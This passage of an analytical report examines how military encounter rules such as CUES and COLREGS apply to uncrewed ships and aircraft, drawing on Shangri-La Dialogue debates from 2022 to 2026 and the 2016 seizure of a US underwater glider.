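# Uncrewed Vessels and Aircraft and the Rules for Military Encounters: The Debate at the Shangri-La Dialogue

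## The encounter rules and who can change them

The Shangri-La Dialogue is an annual defence summit in Singapore. The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London-based research institute, has run it since 2002. Defence ministers and senior officers from Asia, the Pacific, Europe and North America attend, along with officials, legislators, academics and journalists. In the plenary sessions, ministers give speeches and take questions from the floor, sometimes from officers of a rival state. In the special sessions, which run at the same time as each other, smaller panels each discuss a single subject. The Dialogue takes no votes and produces no binding text. A minister can complain there about a dangerous interception or propose a rule against it, but other bodies have to make the rule.

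Most of the existing rules date from when every warship had a crew. Navies now also operate uncrewed vessels and aircraft, steered remotely by a person or by software alone. How far the rules apply to these craft depends on the rules' wording and on which governments or navies can amend them.

### The layers of rules

The international regulations for preventing collisions at sea (COLREGS) are the oldest of the encounter rules discussed here and the only ones that set binding traffic rules. They are a 1972 convention under the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations shipping agency. They bind member states and all vessels under their flags, including warships, on the high seas and in all connected waters that seagoing ships can use. Ships must keep a lookout by sight and hearing. When two power-driven ships meet head-on, both must turn to starboard; when two are crossing,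 the one that has the other on its starboard side must keep clear. Ships use lights, shapes and sound signals to show what they are and what they are doing. The regulations do not cover aiming weapons or mock attacks. Member states can amend them through the IMO, but the process is slow.

The Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea (CUES, here the Code) adds the military rules. It belongs to the Western Pacific Naval Symposium (WPNS), a forum of navies founded in 1987. The forum's 21 members agreed to the Code in Qingdao, China, on 22 April 2014 (Le Mière, *Managing unplanned encounters at sea*, 2014). The Code is voluntary, and navies outside the forum may also use it on the same terms. In 2019, the Philippine Navy practised it with Taiwan's navy, which is not a party to the Code.

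China and the United States also have their own agreement, a memorandum on rules of behaviour for safe air and maritime encounters that their defence ministries signed in 2014. According to the Center for Maritime Strategy, it was one of the few concrete results of the Sunnylands summit between Presidents Obama and Xi, and the White House wanted it signed before Obama's trip to Asia that November. A 2015 supplement added an annex on encounters between aircraft. The memorandum covers only the two countries' forces, so it is easier to amend than the Code because only the two ministries need to agree. It is also voluntary. Koh (2023), in *Confidence and Security Building Measures in Southeast Asia's Maritime Domain*, notes that in May 2016, within a year of the air annex, two Chinese fighters flew within 15 metres of an American reconnaissance aircraft east of Hainan. American officials called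 this a violation.

The US–China Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) of 1998 commits the two sides to hold meetings where their officers discuss such encounters. The officers can review how both forces have carried out the rules of behaviour, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold military maritime consultative agreement working group meeting* (2026) reports that they did so in Shanghai in November 2026. But the agreement contains no traffic rules and gives nobody the power to decide who was at fault. For encounters in the air, there are also the voluntary Guidelines for Air Military Encounters, which the ten defence ministers of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) issued in 2018 and which China and the United States support only "in principle".

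### What a commander should do under the Code

A bilingual transcription on a Japanese blog, *洋上での不慮の遭遇をした場合の行動基準(CUES) v1.0* (2019), reproduces the first three chapters of the 2014 CUES text. The text defines an unplanned encounter as one in which naval ships or naval aircraft of one state meet those of another "casually or unexpectedly". Forces with a scheduled meeting use the procedures their commands have agreed on.

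Under the Code, commanders should keep a safe distance at all times, but it gives no figure. It lists factors to weigh: visibility, traffic (especially fishing fleets), how well both ships can manoeuvre, wind, current, nearby hazards, engine reliability, crew training, and how well each side understands the other's intentions. A number would have been easier to check. Without one, two captains can disagree in good faith about whether the distance was safe.

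A short list of acts follows, which "the prudent commander might generally avoid":

- aiming guns, missiles, torpedo tubes or fire-control radars (the radars that direct weapons onto a target) at the other ship or aircraft
- firing signal rockets, weapons or other objects towards it, except in distress
- shining lights on a ship's bridge or into a cockpit
- using lasers in a way that harms people or damages equipment
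- aerobatics and mock attacks near a ship

"Might generally avoid" is weak wording even for a voluntary document, and nobody enforces it. The WPNS does not arbitrate disputes, which the text leaves to the states concerned. When a Chinese warship pointed a laser at an American patrol aircraft west of Guam in early 2020, the US Navy said publicly that this violated the Code, but the Code provided no further step.

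Much of the rest covers communication. Radio is the preferred method and English the default language. Ships call each other on VHF channel 16, the ordinary maritime calling channel, and call aircraft on 121.5 or 243 MHz. A vocabulary of standard signals allows a crew with little English to send and decode instructions.

Suppose a frigate and a destroyer from different navies approach each other at dusk. The frigate's radar shows a contact eight nautical miles away, to starboard, on a crossing course. The watch officer doesn't know the ship's name, so the officer calls "unknown station" on channel 16 and gives the contact's position, course and speed so that its crew knows the call is for them. The officer also gives the frigate's call sign and nationality. The destroyer replies with its international call sign, and the two ships agree on a working channel.

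The captains may now exchange positions and intentions, though the Code leaves that to their judgement. Under COLREGS, the frigate must keep clear because it has the destroyer on its starboard side. Its captain announces a turn to starboard at T2030, the Code's notation for an action that begins at 20:30 universal time. The frigate turns and sounds one short blast, the COLREGS signal for a turn to starboard, and the destroyer holds its course. Neither crew aims weapons or fire-control radars at the other ship, and a helicopter in the air makes no mock attack runs. If the destroyer never answers the radio, the frigate's captain can still follow COLREGS but has to guess what the destroyer will do where those rules don't apply.

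The U.S. 7th Fleet notice *7th Fleet Ships Emphasize CUES Training* (2014) described ships and aircraft training to use the Code about two weeks after the vote. In 2015 Admiral Michelle Howard of the U.S. Navy told reporters that the USS *Fort Worth* had used the Code with a Chinese warship in the South China Sea and that the encounter had been professional. The two navies had agreed in advance to use it if they met, according to the report U.S. Pacific Command carried.

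Koh concludes that the Code is "generally effective" for navies, citing the US Pacific Fleet commander's statement in October 2019 that 99 percent of the fleet's interactions with Chinese forces had been safe. That figure is one side's count, and it does not show how much the Code contributed, since most captains would avoid a collision anyway. American officers have given more specific evidence, saying that Chinese crews communicated better after 2014 than before.

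### Coast guards, territorial waters and submarines

The Code covers naval ships and naval aircraft. It does not cover coast guards or irregular forces such as China's maritime militia, which consists of fishing and other civilian boats that work under state direction. The Code therefore does not apply to much of the friction in the South China Sea, such as the near-collision between Chinese and Philippine coast guard ships at Second Thomas Shoal in April 2023.

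Several governments have tried to close this gap. In August 2015 the US Navy proposed extending the rules to the China Coast Guard, and in March 2016 Singapore proposed extending them to both naval and coast guard forces. In *Incident Prevention and Mitigation In The Asia Pacific Littorals* (2017), Ong-Webb, Koh and Bernard Miranda compared a "phased" with a "blanket" extension and thought the choice would depend on the political climate. None of these proposals has led to an amendment that includes coast guards. Koh gives two reasons. First, some governments were still merging several law enforcement agencies into one and could not easily commit the new agency to a code. Second, coast guards work under domestic law, often in waters their governments regard as their own, so agreeing to common rules with a rival claimant can look like conceding sovereignty.

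It is less clear whether the Code applies in territorial waters, the belt of up to 12 nautical miles in which a coastal state is sovereign. Le Mière described the Code as a set of procedures for ships and aircraft that meet beyond those waters. The first three chapters of version 1.0 contain no such limit, and the definition of an encounter depends on who meets, regardless of location. Senior Captain Ren Xiaofeng, who headed the Chinese navy's maritime safety policy research, said in 2014 that whether, when and where the rules applied was a subject for bilateral talks. The question became practical in October 2015, when the USS *Lassen* sailed through the limits that China asserts around artificial islands in the South China Sea. MarineLink reported at the time that the US–Chinese protocols had exceptions and that the two sides sometimes read them differently. In September 2016, ASEAN and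 China adopted a joint statement on applying the Code in the South China Sea, which helps among those eleven governments but does not include the United States.

The definition of a naval ship does include submarines, but the rules lack a procedure for encounters with them. A submerged submarine cannot show flags or lights or answer on channel 16. The only passage on submarines in the conduct chapter concerns exercises, during which surface ships should consider using signals to show that a submarine is in the area. Singapore proposed a separate underwater version of the rules in 2016.

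### Uncrewed craft in the wording

The Code's definition of "naval aircraft" includes helicopters, fixed-wing aircraft and "unmanned aerial system or vehicles". A commander should therefore not aim a fire-control radar at a naval drone, just as they should not aim one at a crewed patrol aircraft. Naval aircraft have weaker duties themselves. They should follow the communication procedures only "to the extent that they are able", so a drone that cannot answer a radio call is covered by the Code but largely excused from its main procedure. The word "naval" may also limit which drones are covered, because the definition lists types of aircraft and does not settle whether an air force drone over the sea counts.

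For craft on the water the text is silent. A "naval ship" includes warships, naval auxiliaries and submarines, with no mention of crewless ones. One could conclude that uncrewed surface vessels stay outside until the WPNS amends the definition, but the wording does not quite force that. A naval auxiliary is any vessel, other than a warship, that the armed forces own or exclusively control and that is on government non-commercial service. Nothing in that sentence requires a crew. The Code also borrows its definitions from COLREGS where it can, and there a vessel is any watercraft that is used, or could be used, as a means of transportation on water. A navy's uncrewed patrol boat fits both definitions comfortably. A small sensor buoy with a motor fits less well, and so does an underwater glider, which is not obviously a submarine either. (Whether an uncrewed vessel can be a "warship" is a separate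 dispute in the law of the sea.)

An amendment would remove a doubt about larger surface vessels and is probably necessary for the smallest craft. But adding a word to the definition would not be enough, because the conduct rules assume there are people aboard. They are addressed to "Commanding Officers and Masters", and crew training is one factor in determining a safe distance. The ban on illuminating a bridge protects the crew's eyes, so it has no purpose on an uncrewed vessel. The provision on interference carries over rather well. A ship that detects interference with its command and control systems should identify the source, inform that station and ask it to isolate the cause. For a vessel that depends on a radio link to its operator, such interference can mean the loss of all control.

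Radio calls are the harder problem, and merchant shipping has it too. The IMO has passed a voluntary code for autonomous ships that keeps COLREGS unchanged, including their sounds, lights and shapes, and adds a duty to continuously monitor all the information needed for safe navigation. The code does not yet require a ship's system to evaluate sound signals or voice calls on VHF, and most autonomous navigation systems could not do so, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Passes Non-Mandatory Safety Code for Autonomous Ships*. In the encounter above, the frigate first made a voice call on VHF. If the other ship were uncrewed, a remote operator would have to answer, and could do so only if they were listening to that channel and had a working link.

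### Revisions since 2014

Anyone competent may suggest a change to the Code by writing to the WPNS secretariat. The member navies decide whether to adopt it, but it is not clear how many must agree. Navies first discussed the Code in 2000. In 2012 China alone rejected it, which delayed adoption until the next meeting. But the U.S. Pacific Fleet said the Code passed in 2014 by "an overwhelming majority" of the voting members, which suggests that unanimity was not formally required. In practice, a code for encounters in the western Pacific would be of little use without the Chinese or the American navy, so each probably has something close to a veto.

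The members approved version 2.0 in October 2018. According to Koh, its definition of a naval ship covered warships, auxiliaries and submarines, the same three categories as in 2014.

The next known revision came in April 2024 at the 19th symposium, again in Qingdao. The forum then had 23 members and seven observers. Xinhua's *China hosts 19th Western Pacific Naval Symposium* (2024) listed the Code and "the unmanned system" among the items for discussion and vote. The Australian Naval Institute reported that delegates adopted the latest version of the Code and deliberated on forming a research working group on uncrewed systems. Its account does not include the outcome or which navy would lead the group.

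No public document appears to show what the 2024 revision changed. Members of the forum get the Code through APAN, an information-sharing website run by the US Department of Defense, and version 1.0 opens with a warning to check for a newer version before relying on it. The discussion of uncrewed craft above may therefore be out of date, since it relies on the 2014 wording and, for ships, on Koh's description of the 2018 definition. The current text may name uncrewed surface vessels, but nobody outside the navies can easily check, even though the Code is meant to make behaviour predictable.

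The working group has not published any terms of reference, list of members or paper either. It could have been expected to report at the 20th symposium, which France hosted in Papeete, Tahiti, from 23 to 26 November 2026. Armada de Chile's *Comandante en Jefe de la Armada expuso el rol de Chile* (2026) highlights a revision of the forum's disaster relief guide and a new checklist for commanding officers on relief operations, but mentions neither the Code nor uncrewed systems. However, it is a press notice about one admiral's visit, so it is weak evidence of what thirty navies discussed.

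The forum's other publicised work in 2026 was similar. China invited members to a seminar and tabletop exercise on earthquake relief in Nanjing in early December, as announced in China Military Online's *2026 Western Pacific Naval Symposium HADR Workshop and Tabletop Exercise* (2026). Uncrewed systems did come up at a medical seminar in Shanghai in October, where delegates from 16 countries discussed "unmanned rescue" and telemedicine, according to China Military Online's *2026 Western Pacific Naval Symposium Medicine Seminar held in Shanghai* (2026).

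## The argument over unsafe intercepts at the Dialogue, 2022–2026

The pandemic prevented the Dialogue from meeting in 2020 and 2021. When it resumed in June 2022, American, Australian and Canadian ministers accused Chinese pilots of flying dangerously close to patrol aircraft in international airspace. Chinese officers blamed the foreign forces for operating so close to China. Both sides have repeated these positions since, usually over a new incident.

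### 2022: chaff in an engine

On 26 May 2022, about two weeks before the Dialogue, a Chinese J-16 fighter intercepted an Australian P-8 maritime patrol aircraft in the South China Sea region. Richard Marles, Australia's new defence minister, described the encounter to reporters in the Australian Department of Defence's *Doorstop interview, Geelong* (2022). The fighter flew very close to the side of the P-8 and released flares. It then accelerated, cut across the P-8's nose and settled just in front of it. It then released a bundle of chaff, a radar decoy containing small pieces of aluminium, some of which the P-8's engine sucked in.

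Lloyd Austin, the US defence secretary, told the Dialogue on 11 June of an "alarming increase" in unsafe aerial intercepts and confrontations at sea by Chinese aircraft and ships. Breaking Defense's *Austin* (2022) reported that his examples included a laser aimed at an Australian P-8, endangering its crew, and a series of intercepts by Chinese fighters. He also promised that American forces would "fly, sail, and operate wherever international law allows", according to Asia News Network's *Austin criticises China’s ‘aggressive’ approach in Indo-Pacific, warns of Ukraine-like chaos*.

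The Australian and Canadian ministers were more careful. Marles's *Address* (2022), given on the same day as Austin's speech, did not mention the intercept. It said that China should accompany its military build-up with "statecraft that reassures" and that the law of the sea applied in all international waters. Marles's government had been in office for three weeks and wanted a more respectful tone with Beijing. He also met the Chinese defence minister, Wei Fenghe, at that Dialogue, which the Australian Department of Defence's *Doorstop, Singapore* (2026) records as the first ministerial meeting between the two governments in several years. This probably explains why his speech left out the intercept.

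Anita Anand, Canada's defence minister, said on the sidelines that Chinese behaviour towards a Canadian patrol aircraft near North Korea was "very concerning and unprofessional". Canada had raised the matter through diplomatic channels, but Anand would not say whether she had raised it with Wei, according to the South China Morning Post's *Canada says it’s raised issue of China’s recent ‘concerning’ aerial behaviour*.

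Wei (2022), in *China's Vision for Regional Order*, replied to Austin the next morning without discussing any particular intercept. Wei said that freedom of navigation was not under threat in the South China Sea, and that China's trade would suffer most if it were. The trouble came from "some big power" that practised "navigation hegemony" by sending "warships and warplanes on a rampage" there. Wei also made a legal point. A country could not champion international rules, he said, while using against others "a convention it has not acceded to itself". He named neither the country nor the convention, but the United States has never ratified the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which it regularly cites against Chinese claims. (Washington's usual answer is that the convention's navigation rules are customary law and bind everyone anyway.)

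Wei agreed that the two militaries should avoid miscalculation and manage risks, but in the speech he proposed nothing about how close a fighter may come to a patrol plane.

### 2023: a near-collision during the Dialogue

A year later, according to U.S. Pacific Fleet, Austin spoke of "an alarming number of risky intercepts" of American and allied aircraft flying lawfully in international airspace. In the latest, about two weeks earlier, a J-16 had flown close to an RC-135, a US Air Force reconnaissance plane. Austin called this "aggressive and unprofessional flying".

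Then, during the Dialogue, a Chinese ship came within 150 metres of the destroyer USS *Chung-Hoon*, which was passing through the Taiwan Strait with a Canadian vessel. The Code sets no minimum distance, but a gap shorter than the destroyer's own length of about 155 metres seems hard to call safe. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Austin Says U.S. Will Continue Push for Open Indo-Pacific*, Austin appealed to China's leaders to rein in such conduct because accidents "could cause things to spiral out of control". He recalled April 2001, when, in the American account, a Chinese pilot rammed a US Navy P-3.

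Austin wanted talks with China as well as safer flying. USNI News' *Austin Says U.S. Will Stand Up to Bullying in the Western Pacific* (2023) reported that he was deeply concerned that China was unwilling to engage on better mechanisms for managing crises between the two militaries.

Canada made its complaint in stages. Anand (2023), in *Remarks by Minister of National Defence Anita Anand to the 2023 Shangri-La*, said that Canadian ships sailed through the Taiwan Strait "in full accordance with international law" and that Canada expected everyone to behave safely and professionally towards its aircraft monitoring UN sanctions against North Korea. A CP-140 Aurora patrol plane had just finished six weeks of that work. She did not say that anyone had behaved otherwise, but she called China "an increasingly disruptive global power".

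That adjective caused a small misunderstanding, recorded in the transcript in IISS's *Second Plenary Session* (2023). Major General Tang Yongsheng of China's National Defense University objected to Anand calling China a "destructive" force. She had said "disruptive", and the chairman, John Chipman, pointed out the difference. Tang's other objection, which did not depend on the translation, was that China's forces had never operated anywhere near Canada.

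Asked to defend the word, Anand gave the example of Chinese intercepts of the sanctions patrols. She said the Chinese pilots had "by and large" flown safely and professionally, but Canada judged some of the intercepts unsafe. According to CTV News' *Canadian military plane subjected to 'unsafe' Chinese intercepts, DND says*, this was at least the second such cluster of intercepts since the previous autumn. When reporters first asked about the intercepts in mid-May, Canada's defence department refused to confirm them, citing security.

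The Pentagon described the same pattern on a larger scale. Garamone's *Defense Leaders See Increase in Risky Chinese Intercepts* reports officials as saying that the "vast majority" of encounters between military aircraft were safe, including many with Chinese forces, but that unsafe ones were increasing. Both can be true, because unsafe encounters could rise steeply from a small number and still be a minority. To check the trend, an outsider would need yearly counts of all intercepts and a fixed definition of an unsafe one. Ministers at the Dialogue instead talked about single incidents, and governments choose which incidents to publish.

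Chinese Lieutenant General He Lei defended the J-16's flight in remarks outside the main hall. He said in the South China Morning Post's *Shangri-La Dialogue* that "close reconnaissance" and other military activities "at China's doorstep" challenged Chinese sovereignty and undermined the country's security.

### What the two sides disagree about

Washington and its allies argue that international law allows foreign ships and aircraft to pass freely beyond a state's territorial waters, and allows military aircraft to observe what they can see and hear from there. They accept that a coastal state that objects can send a fighter to inspect the aircraft. Most Chinese pilots do this safely, so Washington and its allies attribute the danger to particular maneuvers, such as cutting across another plane's nose or dropping chaff in front of its engines, rather than to the presence of a foreign plane.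 They say China has already accepted rules against such flying and now only needs to follow them.

The claim about agreed rules is weaker for the allies than for the United States. The Australian P-8, the Canadian Aurora and the American RC-135 were all air force planes, which the Code may not cover, and the memorandum on rules of behaviour covers only American and Chinese forces. An Australian or Canadian crew can therefore cite general international law, the ASEAN guidelines and an argument that the Code ought to apply. In their speeches, Marles in 2022 and Anand in 2023 relied on the law of the sea and professional conduct, and neither mentioned the Code.

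Beijing argues that nearly all the risk arises on China's side of the ocean, because American and allied planes patrol near China, while Chinese planes do not patrol near Canada, as Tang said. Unlike a ship passing through, a reconnaissance plane gathers information about forces its side might one day have to fight, and few governments would be relaxed about that off their own coast. Every such flight carries some chance of a collision, even with two careful pilots, and only the visiting state can reduce the number of flights. Rules for polite intercepts would not reduce the number of flights and might even increase it, since they make close reconnaissance safer for the side that does it.

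Both arguments can be right. Fewer patrols would mean fewer collisions, and a pilot who drops chaff in front of another plane's engines is still responsible for doing so. But nothing in the Chinese argument explains why a fighter pilot has to fly dangerously to object to a patrol, and none of the Chinese officers quoted here offered a reason. The argument is also less convincing for the Canadian flights, which were monitoring UN Security Council sanctions that China, as a permanent member, could have vetoed. The allied argument rests on the flights being lawful, but a lawful flight can still be a bad risk on a particular day.

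Using uncrewed aircraft would weaken the allied complaint, because the danger to the people on board is central to it. Marles spoke of the threat to the P-8's crew, and Anand said Canada would always stand up for the safety of its aircrews. If a J-16 drops chaff into a drone's engine, the owner may lose an expensive machine, but no crew would be at risk. China's objection to close reconnaissance would remain the same, because a drone can collect the same information.

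### 2024 and 2025: sonar, coast guards and Cold War rules

Marles was more direct in 2024. Australian Defence Magazine's *Marles addresses regional stability* reported that in his plenary speech he raised two recent incidents that had put Australian personnel at serious risk of injury. A Chinese warship had switched on its sonar while Australian naval divers were in the water, and a Chinese fighter had released flares in the path of an Australian naval helicopter. He also called Chinese ramming and water cannon attacks on Philippine vessels a serious escalation.

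Canada's defence minister, by contrast, warned of miscalculation and error but did not mention intercepts in *Remarks by Minister of National Defence Bill Blair at IISS Shangri-La Dialogue* (Blair, 2024). He instead reported on a meeting with his Chinese counterpart, Dong Jun, the first between the two countries' defence ministers in over 11 years.

The fullest discussion of encounter rules came on 31 May 2025, in a special session on maritime security. IISS's *Cooperative Maritime Security in the Asia-Pacific* (2025) gives the questions and answers. Riho Aizawa, a research fellow at Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, said some analysts expected a future war to start with an accident at sea, and asked the panel how to stop such an accident from escalating. She said navies had the Code and bilateral mechanisms, while arrangements between coast guards seemed less developed, and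 asked whether a communication mechanism for coast guards would be a critical step.

Two of the five panellists commanded coast guards, and neither took up the idea of a common code. Admiral Seguchi Yoshio of Japan spoke of shared values, best practices and the regional and global coast guard summits that Japan organises. Lieutenant General Le Quang Dao of Vietnam mentioned memorandums of understanding between countries and the need to train law enforcement agencies to respect other forces. He also quoted a Vietnamese saying about making big things small and small things nothing. Chile's undersecretary of defence, Ricardo Montero Allende, recommended more bilateral and multilateral meetings.

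Admiral Sir Tony Radakin, the head of the British armed forces, asked people not to "catastrophise". He accepted that incidents might happen but said "I just reject" the idea that they suddenly spiral into war, because states know the risks and manage them at the time. Austin had argued the opposite two years earlier. Radakin gave no examples, but the 2001 collision that Austin cited supports Radakin's view better than Austin's. A Chinese pilot died and China held the American crew after they landed on Hainan, yet no fighting followed. But this is one case, from a time when Chinese forces were much weaker, so it does not prove much.

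Radakin still thought extra rules might be warranted. He said he had served at sea during the Cold War, when such mechanisms existed with Russia. New ones, he said, might cover how close two forces may come to each other, particularly during military manoeuvres, and how they manage their flying and their sonar. Rules on sonar would have been relevant to the Australian divers. In his account, governments first need clear communication and the political authority to talk, and only then can officers write procedures. He had recently been to Beijing to establish channels between the two militaries, which he told the session was "much more basic" than cooperation.

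Rear Admiral Hu Gangfeng, vice president of China's National Defense University, answered a question about the British aircraft carrier then on its way to Asia. He at first called such voyages "no big deal" and compared them to those of the fifteenth-century admiral Zheng He. But he then cited *The Book of Why*, by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, on cause and effect. He argued that sending warships far from home and close to other countries inevitably creates some risk, even when nobody means any harm. The fundamental remedy, he said, was therefore to avoid provoking other countries or infringing on their sovereignty and security. His argument was a milder form of Beijing's position from 2022 and 2023.

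Hu also made a technical recommendation that militaries strictly control their front-line activities and comply with existing international rules for air and sea. He said China had "actively promoted and signed the third version" of one set of rules, but the transcript marks its name as inaudible.

Hu and Radakin were closer on this than on anything else. Both wanted front-line commanders to follow set procedures. Radakin was open to writing new ones, while Hu wanted compliance with the ones China had already signed. Neither mentioned uncrewed craft.

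### 2026: undersea drones and undersea cables

China's defence minister did not attend in 2025 or 2026. Hu called the absence a normal arrangement in 2025. The 2026 agenda included uncrewed craft, mostly underwater ones. On 30 May, Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States announced a joint project on uncrewed undersea vehicles under AUKUS, their security partnership. Each country will keep its own vehicles, and the project will develop payloads, shared standards and common control systems for them. The UK Government's *AUKUS Pillar II fact sheet* (2026) lists surveillance, reconnaissance and strike, anti-submarine warfare, electronic warfare and the protection of seabed infrastructure among the payloads' uses. Delivery starts in 2027.

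Marles said Australia's share was around $80 million in a press conference that the Australian Department of Defence transcribed the next day. He said one of the vehicles that might carry the payloads was the Ghost Shark, a large long-range craft made in Sydney that the Australian navy already has. A reporter asked whether these drones would become more active in the waters around Taiwan, and Marles replied that Australia needed to be as capable as possible under the sea. When the reporter asked if the project was aimed at China, he said it was not about any particular country.

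No one at the press conference asked what should happen if a Chinese ship met one of these vehicles. The Code's 2014 text would be of little help, since it has no procedure even for meeting a crewed submarine.

The other announcement of 30 May concerned cables and pipelines. Seventeen countries from Europe, the Middle East, Southeast Asia and Oceania endorsed the Guiding Principles for Underwater Infrastructure Defence Exchanges, or GUIDE, which set out shared principles and areas for cooperation between their defence ministries. Neither the United States nor China is on the list in *17 Countries Launch GUIDE Framework for Cross-Regional Defence Cooperation* (Singapore Ministry of Defence, 2026). Dobell (2026) noted in *At sea amid ships, cables & drones* how cautious the text is. GUIDE is voluntary and creates no new legal obligations. Members will consult on how to identify attackers and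 respond outside territorial waters.

Singapore, which led the work, deliberately chose a small group. Chan (2026), in *Speech by Minister for Defence, Mr Chan Chun Sing*, said that in new domains countries "cannot be held hostage by the lowest common denominator" and should form coalitions of the able and willing. The WPNS has to revise the Code with both the Chinese and American navies taking part, so a group like GUIDE can move faster. But any rules such a group wrote for encounters between uncrewed craft would not cover the two navies whose encounters cause the most worry.

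American and Chinese officers met under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) in Hawaii on 28 and 29 May 2026, as the Dialogue was opening in Singapore.

Several speakers in 2026 discussed subjects related to rules for uncrewed craft without addressing the rules themselves. In *Address to the 2026 Shangri-La Dialogue*, Marles (2026) listed six large optionally crewed surface vessels and autonomous undersea systems among Australia's purchases. He also called for closing legal gaps, but he meant those that make it hard to hold anyone accountable for cut cables and other covert pressure at sea. At the press conference, he said that "the rules of the road at sea" should also apply to the seabed, again referring to the protection of cables. Chan said that no government wants an uncontrollable AI-enabled weapons system, and pointed to the talks on military AI that Singapore had convened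 with the Netherlands and South Korea.

No minister or officer in these speeches and question sessions asked for the encounter rules to cover uncrewed craft. They discussed the craft as equipment to buy and the rules as a matter between crews. The argument for extending the rules to such craft comes mainly from analysts.

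## Two uncrewed craft lost in encounters, and what the rules said

The United States has already lost uncrewed craft in encounters like those the ministers debated. In 2016 a Chinese navy ship took an American underwater glider from the South China Sea, and in 2023 a Russian fighter collided with an American drone over the Black Sea. Both cases are a hard test for rules that aim to prevent accidents, because the Chinese and Russian crews meant to interfere.

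### The glider, December 2016

USNS *Bowditch* is an oceanographic survey ship that the US Navy runs with a civilian crew. On 15 December 2016 it was recovering two underwater gliders about 50 nautical miles northwest of Subic Bay in the Philippines. The gliders measured salinity, temperature and the speed of sound. The Pentagon called the glider system unclassified, but navies use such data to predict how far sonar will carry.

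American officials said that a Chinese submarine rescue ship had been following the *Bowditch*, according to NPR's *China Says It Will Return Seized U.S. Underwater Drone In 'Appropriate' Way* (2016). The Chinese ship launched a small boat, which picked up one of the gliders. A Pentagon spokesman said the whole incident took place within a 500-yard area, according to Cronk's *Chinese Seize U.S. Navy Underwater Drone in South China Sea*. The *Bowditch* asked by radio for the glider back. The Chinese crew acknowledged the messages but ignored the request and sailed off, announcing, "We are returning to normal operations." Nobody fired a shot. On 19 December the same ship handed the glider to the destroyer USS *Mustin* near the site of the seizure.

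China's defence ministry said its sailors had found "unidentified equipment" and examined it to protect passing ships. A spokesman, Yang Yujun, accused Washington of dramatising the matter. Safety might explain why the sailors lifted the glider out of the water, but not why they left with it after the *Bowditch*'s crew had told them whose it was. American officials said the glider was clearly marked.

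Yang also gave a reason that fits the conduct better. He said China "resolutely opposes" close-in reconnaissance and military surveys and wanted the United States to stop them. Chinese officers later raised the same objection to patrol planes at the Dialogue. But objecting to surveys is not a legal ground for taking the equipment, and Beijing never settled on one. According to Lawfare's *Water Wars*, the ministry said the seizure happened in "Chinese waters" and the *People's Daily* said China's "jurisdictional waters", while the political scientist Taylor Fravel found that it happened outside even the nine-dash line, the boundary China draws around its claims in the South China Sea. A week later the Pentagon still did not know whether the ship's own officers or someone in Beijing had decided to seize the craft.

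The Code was of little use here. Its radio procedures are meant to let two crews reach each other, which these crews had done. Its list of acts to avoid does not mention taking another navy's equipment. Yan Yan, a maritime law expert at a Chinese government think tank, thought the Code could not apply to underwater drones, according to Huang in *China and US ‘need rules’ for underwater drone clashes*. When the Pentagon announced the glider's return, it complained of a breach of international law and of "standards of professionalism for conduct between navies at sea", but did not cite the Code. It promised to raise any further findings through diplomatic channels and the MMCA, according to DoD News' *Statement by Pentagon Press Secretary Peter Cook* (2016).

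### Ship, warship or state property

The Pentagon called the glider a "sovereign immune vessel". Sovereign immunity means no other state may board, seize or otherwise interfere with the craft. Whether the glider had immunity does not depend entirely on whether it was a vessel.

Schmitt and Goddard (2017), in *International law and the military use of unmanned maritime systems*, note that the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea never defines "ship" or "vessel". Its drafters evidently assumed ships would have crews, since they required each flag state to give its ships a master, qualified officers and a suitable crew. The pollution conventions, by contrast, define ships to include almost anything that floats. On Schmitt and Goddard's reading, COLREGS cover uncrewed craft that can carry goods or people, but not underwater vehicles. (They took the seized device for a wave glider, which works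 at the surface, but the Pentagon described it as an underwater device.) A lawyer could still argue that the Law of the Sea Convention should cover large uncrewed craft because it was meant to govern everything at sea, or that customary law will come to cover them as states use them. In 2017 Schmitt and Goddard thought it was too early for any firm conclusion.

The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand have since taken the position that uncrewed craft are ships in at least some situations, according to Fletcher, Lesse and colleagues (2025) in *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems*. Britain registered 23 uncrewed craft in 2021. But these five countries are close partners, and Fletcher and colleagues do not yet find enough agreement for a customary rule.

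The convention defines a warship as a ship that belongs to a state's armed forces, carries external marks of its nationality, is commanded by a commissioned officer and has a crew under military discipline. Schmitt and Goddard conclude that an uncrewed craft cannot meet this definition as written. The US Navy disagrees. Under its current handbook for commanders, the officer and crew can do their work remotely.

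In *The US is Trying to Unilaterally Shape the International Rules*, Valencia (2022), a maritime analyst affiliated with China's National Institute for South China Sea Studies, rejects that reading and argues that declaring a drone a warship does not make it one. He doubts that most US Navy drones are vessels, because they transport nothing. He adds that foreign states need a coastal state's consent to use research equipment in its exclusive economic zone, the belt of up to 200 nautical miles in which it controls the resources. He thinks the United States should negotiate the law on drones with Russia and China, especially as it has not ratified the convention it is interpreting.

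Valencia has the stronger argument about warships, since the convention plainly requires them to have a crew. But that does little to justify the seizure. Warship status matters most in war, when only warships may attack the enemy. In peacetime the convention gives practically the same immunity to any government ship on non-commercial service. Even if the glider was not a ship, it was American state property, which has its own immunity. Schmitt and Goddard call that principle well established, if poorly understood, and consider the American position sound. Germany's naval manual is narrower and gives immunity to craft controlled from an immune ship, so a glider on a pre-programmed route might not qualify. If Valencia is right about research consent, the complaint would be for the Philippines to make, since its coast was 50 miles away.

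The definition of a ship has more practical effect on passage. Foreign ships may cross a state's territorial waters without permission as long as their passage is innocent. An uncrewed craft may have no such right if it is not a ship, which some coastal states might prefer. Underwater vehicles that count as ships must travel on the surface to use the right. They also may not carry out surveys or collect information to the coastal state's prejudice, so a survey glider would lose the right by doing its normal work.

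Objects simpler than a glider raise the same dispute. In June 2024 the China Coast Guard retrieved electronic devices that a US military aircraft had reportedly dropped near Second Thomas Shoal. Jiang (2024), in *Suspected US submarine detection condemned*, reports that Chinese state media described them as unidentified and that the defence ministry condemned what it called American provocations. Dang reported in the South China Morning Post that a video posted by a state broadcaster's channel appeared to show a plane with US Navy markings releasing one. The devices were submarine-detecting sensors rather than ships, and the Code does not cover coast guards, so any American claim would have to rest on the devices being state property. That claim would be weak if the Navy never meant to collect them.

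### The drone over the Black Sea, March 2023

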